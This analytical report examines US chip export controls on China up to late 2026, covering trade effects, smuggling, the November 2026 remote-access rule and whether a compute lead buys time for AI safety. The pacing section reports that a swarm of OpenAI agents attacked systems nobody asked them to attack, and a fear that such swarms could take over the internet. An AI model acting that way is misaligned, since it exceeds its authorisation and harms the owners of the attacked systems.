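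Washington's reversals in 2025 and 2026 offer a more direct test. When Washington offered the H20 again and then the H200, Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and admitted only a small share of the licensed H200s. If American denial was driving Chinese policy, Beijing should have relaxed that policy in response to these offers. *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (Ruwitch, 2025) reported that China's chip industry was still working hard to escape Western restrictions as Trump appeared ready to loosen them. A year later, Rhodium Group expected Beijing to continue the same policy.

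This episode is good evidence for Allen's claim that American policy cannot change China's goal. But it came after seven years of American restrictions, including the brief ban on the H20, so Chinese officials had good reason not to treat the new supply as permanent. It is therefore weak evidence of what China would have done if the United States had never imposed controls.

Huang was right that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, but looser American export rules cannot restore China's dependence on them unless Beijing allows their import.

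### What the trade data show

Economists have studied where trade went after the controls, which is easier to measure than technological progress. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, used monthly exports of chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment in 32 customs categories from January 2017 to August 2024. The data cover the United States, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore.

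Researchers looked at four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023. They asked whether exports of the restricted products to China changed more than exports of the same products to other countries, and more than exports to China of chip-industry products that the controls did not cover. These comparisons are meant to remove the effects of a worldwide slump in one product or a general change in Chinese demand.

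| Exports to China | Estimated effect of the controls |
|---|---|
| US chips | down 21% |
| US equipment | no statistically significant change |
| Equipment from the other exporters, on average | up 66.2% |
| EU equipment | up 139% |
| Japanese equipment | up 65% |

The average increase for the other exporters is worth about $11.45 billion a year. It appeared roughly eight months after the controls and persisted. Taiwan's exports of both chips and equipment fell instead, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with the American industry. A shorter version, *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), concludes that unilateral controls may redirect supply chains instead of constraining them.

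The result is evidence against the idea that American controls alone could cut Chinese factories off from machines. It also suggests that, at least at first, China did not retreat into a closed bloc, because it replaced American supply with European and Japanese machines as well as Chinese ones.

The customs categories also mix advanced machines with older ones that China could still buy legally, so the figures fit Allen's view that the controls changed the type of equipment China bought more than the amount. Equipment exports to the rest of the world were falling from late 2022, which may have freed machines for Chinese buyers and made the increase look larger. Some of the growth in exports from Singapore may come from the US toolmaker Applied Materials, which manufactures there.

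*Export Controls and the Economics of National Security* (Fan, Handley and Limão, 2026) combines American control classifications and licensing data with a model of production and trade. It compares a scenario without special controls on adversaries with scenarios in which the United States acts alone or with partners. According to Nordqvist's summary of the paper in *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together* (2026), coordinated controls cut the targeted countries' imports substantially more than American controls alone.

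They also found that controls burdened American exports less when the buying country belonged to a multilateral control regime, a group of countries that coordinate their restrictions. Export costs were 15 to 29 log points lower for these buyers, or about 16 to 34 percent. In another paper, covering 1965 to 2010, Fan, Handley and Limão (2026) estimated that joint membership of such a regime raised trade between members about as much as a preferential trade agreement. Allies that coordinate controls may therefore trade more with one another, which could help form an American-led bloc even if the controls did nothing to speed up China's own efforts.

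The closest evidence on Chinese innovation, which none of these estimates measures, comes from other research summarised by Bonnet and colleagues. It found more innovation among targeted Chinese companies that had relied on American imports, and less among their American suppliers. That supports the critics, although a company that innovates more may still be unable to manufacture an advanced chip. The evidence on American companies is mixed, because Andreas Schumacher's 2024 study for CSIS, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), found no harm to innovation across thirty firms.

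### How far the split had gone by late 2026

China had moved furthest towards a separate supply in chips, but it still did not have enough. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. Three Chinese internet companies later ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro cards. The figures cover different years and very different chips, but they suggest that Huawei could not meet much of the Chinese demand.

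Imran Khalid (2026) reported in *The Chip War with China Is Failing* that Huawei was building factories in Shenzhen to make 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale as early as 2026. Khalid takes this as a sign that the controls are failing. The factories would increase the supply of chips, but TSMC reached the 7-nanometre level in 2018.

Memory is another constraint. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Chinese companies were making HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, and planned to ship HBM3 by 2026. Nvidia's H100 used HBM3 in 2022. The paper describes Huawei's Ascend 910C as the best Chinese AI chip, though weaker than Nvidia's top designs.

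American chipmakers also depend on China, so neither side could break off trade without damaging its own factories. Ruberry (2026) reported in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that China supplies more than 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials and has some 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

Huawei has had so few chips to spare that it has had little chance to build a bloc abroad. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. Saudi Arabia's Humain chose American technology for its much larger project with Amazon. These choices may reflect American pressure and Huawei's shortages as much as loyalty to Washington, so they could change if Huawei had more chips to sell.

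Europe is less comfortable with its dependence on the United States. A study by the EU Institute for Security Studies and Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, found that officials in Brussels now worry almost as much about American leverage as about Chinese leverage, according to The Next Web's *China and US risks leave Europe’s chip sector facing a bleak future* (2026). This worry gives Europe a reason to build more of its own technology, but not to switch to Huawei.

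The separation was incomplete for years, because Chinese companies could use cloud services to rent American chips in other countries' data centres. The US government did not move to restrict this until November 2026.

Models cross the divide between Chinese and American technology in both directions. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800. DeepSeek's chief executive said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Shortages of computing power may encourage Chinese companies to publish their models' weights, since other people can then run the models on their own chips, many of them American.

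In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

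The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. If Congress agreed, the United States would be dividing AI models themselves into blocs, even though many American companies prefer to use technology from both sides.

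## The November 2026 rule and the argument that controls buy time for safety

The controls can give American developers time for safety work only if they limit the compute that Chinese companies use. By 2026, Chinese companies had two large sources of American chips outside the licensing system. Smugglers brought restricted chips into China through other countries, and data centres abroad rented chips to Chinese customers, mostly legally.

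### Smuggled and rented chips

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s, or fewer of Nvidia's newer chips, which use more power. Even half a million chips would be at least five times the number of H200s that Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales to China could account for.

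*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presents some of the firm's evidence. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that goes to Malaysia and then to China appears as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The mismatch therefore shows that many servers reach China through other countries. It does not show that they contain restricted chips, because the customs category also covers ordinary servers, which China can buy freely.

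Prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. They value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips drawing 0.3 gigawatts, or a fifth of the firm's estimate. The rest of the estimate depends on other years, other routes and private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The public figures make large-scale smuggling very likely but can't confirm the total.

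Renting was simpler, since a Chinese developer could use chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials were investigating, shows how renting and smuggling could overlap. Chris McGuire writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new Singapore entity three weeks after the October 2023 rule restricted sales to Chinese-owned companies worldwide. Four days later it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but it signed Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and bought AI chips worth billions. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

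Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had paused its investigation and delayed the listing for months.

On 3 December Jensen Huang, by then back as Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking Nvidia chips to China. He said he had not known that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and he did not say how many it had received. McGuire considers that number the most important thing the hearings needed to establish. It also matters for safety, because American developers need to know how much compute China has to judge how long they can slow down without falling behind.

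### What the rule restricts

In mid-November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on remote access that also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect on 19 November. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

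Its main provision covers data centres anywhere in the world that serve companies that are based in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or have a parent company there. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its AI chips will go into a data centre that gives such companies more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, the training threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights. The limit allows ordinary business use but not renting enough compute to train a leading model.

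Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the compute in "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work and data as a single system. The requirement also covers a later change of use, for example when an operator buys chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese company. It probably doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s at each of many unconnected sites. That setup would be poor for training a large model but could work well for running finished ones.

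Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, although their suppliers must report the shipments and the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to the exempt companies. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. This will probably give American companies more of the region's cloud business and tie these countries more closely to an American-led bloc.

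Chinese companies can still get around the controls by operating inside the United States. McGuire notes that Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, can buy AI chips without a licence. Chinese companies can also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. McGuire expects Congress to pass three further measures by the end of 2026, including one that would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months and another that would ban the export of all ASML's immersion lithography machines to China.

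### Reactions in Beijing and Southeast Asia

The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry said the rule departed from what Xi and Trump had agreed, and that the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The two leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen within days.

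Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should follow the new rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021. The government planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington sent official requirements, and it was also investigating alleged re-exports, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

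Two weeks later Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rule without knowing who had bought the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he asked Washington for the names.

Lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres before the rule, according to bankers cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Some of those projects depend on Chinese customers. Malaysia was already working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling, and its response to the rule shows little sign of a turn towards Chinese chips. But Huawei had few to sell, so this was a weak test of Malaysia's loyalty.

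### Why slowing down might require slowing China

BIS did not mention gaining time for safety work when it announced the rule. Allen defended American leadership in AI in testimony in December 2025 and did not make the safety argument either. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of the AI company Anthropic, who testified the same day, wanted the United States and its allies to keep as large a lead as possible.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, linked the controls to safety in two essays in the autumn of 2026. His argument has roughly five steps:

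1. AI companies need more time to make their models safe.
2. They should not get that time by stopping altogether, because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.
3. The leader can therefore slow down only as far as its lead allows, and for longer if its rivals also slow down.
4. Export controls slow China.
5. The leader will use the extra time for safety.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that safety work needs more time. He says that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He also cites a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack, and fears that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks even an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger.

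In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed speed limits on using AI to improve AI and restated his earlier plan to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

Rhodium Group state the third step more strongly than Amodei does, arguing that the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows at the same time. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei as saying that the United States already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If so, a short slowdown could begin without the controls, though they would allow a longer one.

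Some writers doubt that China has to be slowed separately. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, since weaker American models would be less useful to Chinese companies. *America First*, a newsletter essay from August 2026, asks whether the United States could slow down alone, since in its view no other country can produce a leading model. A slowdown by the United States alone would work best while Chinese companies mainly follow American ones, and would buy less time once Chinese companies could advance on their own.

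### How much time a larger compute gap buys

Rhodium Group modelled two policies. Under the lenient one, the US government lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. Under the strict one, it enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the ratio of compute in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms.

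| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium expects strict enforcement to raise the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030, though, Chinese output matters about as much as American policy. Critics of the controls fear that strict enforcement would make China's output grow faster. If it turned slow growth into fast growth, the gap in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is between the two policies.

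To convert these ratios into time, suppose that compute on both sides grows fivefold a year. If the gap is also fivefold, China would reach today's American level in one year. In general, the lead in months is 12 × ln(gap) ÷ ln(5).

A 6-fold gap gives about 13.4 months and a 12-fold gap gives 18.5, so doubling the gap adds about five months. The 17-fold gap would give about 21 months. If compute grew only threefold a year, doubling the gap would add seven to eight months.

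The illustration is too simple because it treats total compute as determining how good a country's best model is. Several competing American developers split the country's compute and use much of it to serve customers. The lead in models also seems shorter than the illustration implies. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acted against export control evasion and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). That implies a current lead of less than a year, and the paper described Chinese AI as trailing closely. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) presented as quickly catching up.

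Chips are still a serious constraint for Chinese developers. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The large orders for Nvidia's weaker cards also suggest a shortage.

Five months would be enough for some useful precautions. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Strict enforcement might therefore let American companies adopt the waiting period without losing ground to China.

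### Will anyone use the lead to slow down?

A larger lead may encourage American companies to keep racing. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) because it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". William Reinsch, a former export control official, prefers speed to restrictions. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he compares the contest to a marathon that a runner can win by running faster or by tripping a rival, and concludes that running faster has always been the better answer. That may be good advice for winning, but it doesn't further Amodei's aim of slowing down.

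The November rule does not require any American company to slow down. To address this, Amodei proposes pairing export controls with legal limits at home. Anthropic has voluntarily delayed a large training run by six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new leading model for AI research. Lifland estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The waiting period, if consistently followed, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks.

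These delays use up very little of the existing lead. In late 2026, American companies' willingness to slow down seems to limit safety work more than the size of their lead over China does. Each company also has American competitors, which chip controls don't hold back.

### Efficiency and distillation

Better methods could shrink the lead even if the controls hold. If Chinese companies learned to get the same results from half the compute, they would erase the five months of lead that come from doubling the compute gap. American companies could often adopt the same methods, though, and apply them to more chips.

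Distillation is a more serious problem because it mainly helps the follower. According to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026), Anthropic complained in July that Chinese rivals were using distillation without permission to close the gap. Chip controls can limit how many models a company trains but can't stop it from learning from an American model's answers.

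If AI models take over most AI research, a lead in compute might instead become more valuable, because a country with more compute could run more of these models. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has only a limited time to use this advantage. Huang and others see AI-assisted research as a normal part of AI development. Much of the case for acting quickly depends on this question, which nobody has settled.

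### The effect on safety talks

Chinese officials and researchers object that Amodei asks for cooperation and containment at once. In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), Stan reports that the commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, so it has a commercial interest in the controls. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

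Anthropic argues that a larger lead would help its efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. China might negotiate more seriously if it could not expect to win a race, but it might also see any slowdown agreement as a way to lock it into second place.

So far the controls have not prevented talks. In September 2026, with most of the chip restrictions still in force, the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a hotline for reporting incidents. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead after the November rule, despite China's threat of countermeasures.

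These events are evidence against the claim that controls make talks impossible. But a dialogue and a hotline are much less than an agreement to slow down, and the controls may have made such an agreement harder to reach.

Lifland thinks such an agreement is probably necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible and use various means to slow China. Even the largest gap in Rhodium's scenarios would equal less than two years under the fivefold growth assumption, so if Lifland is right, controls alone could not provide enough time.
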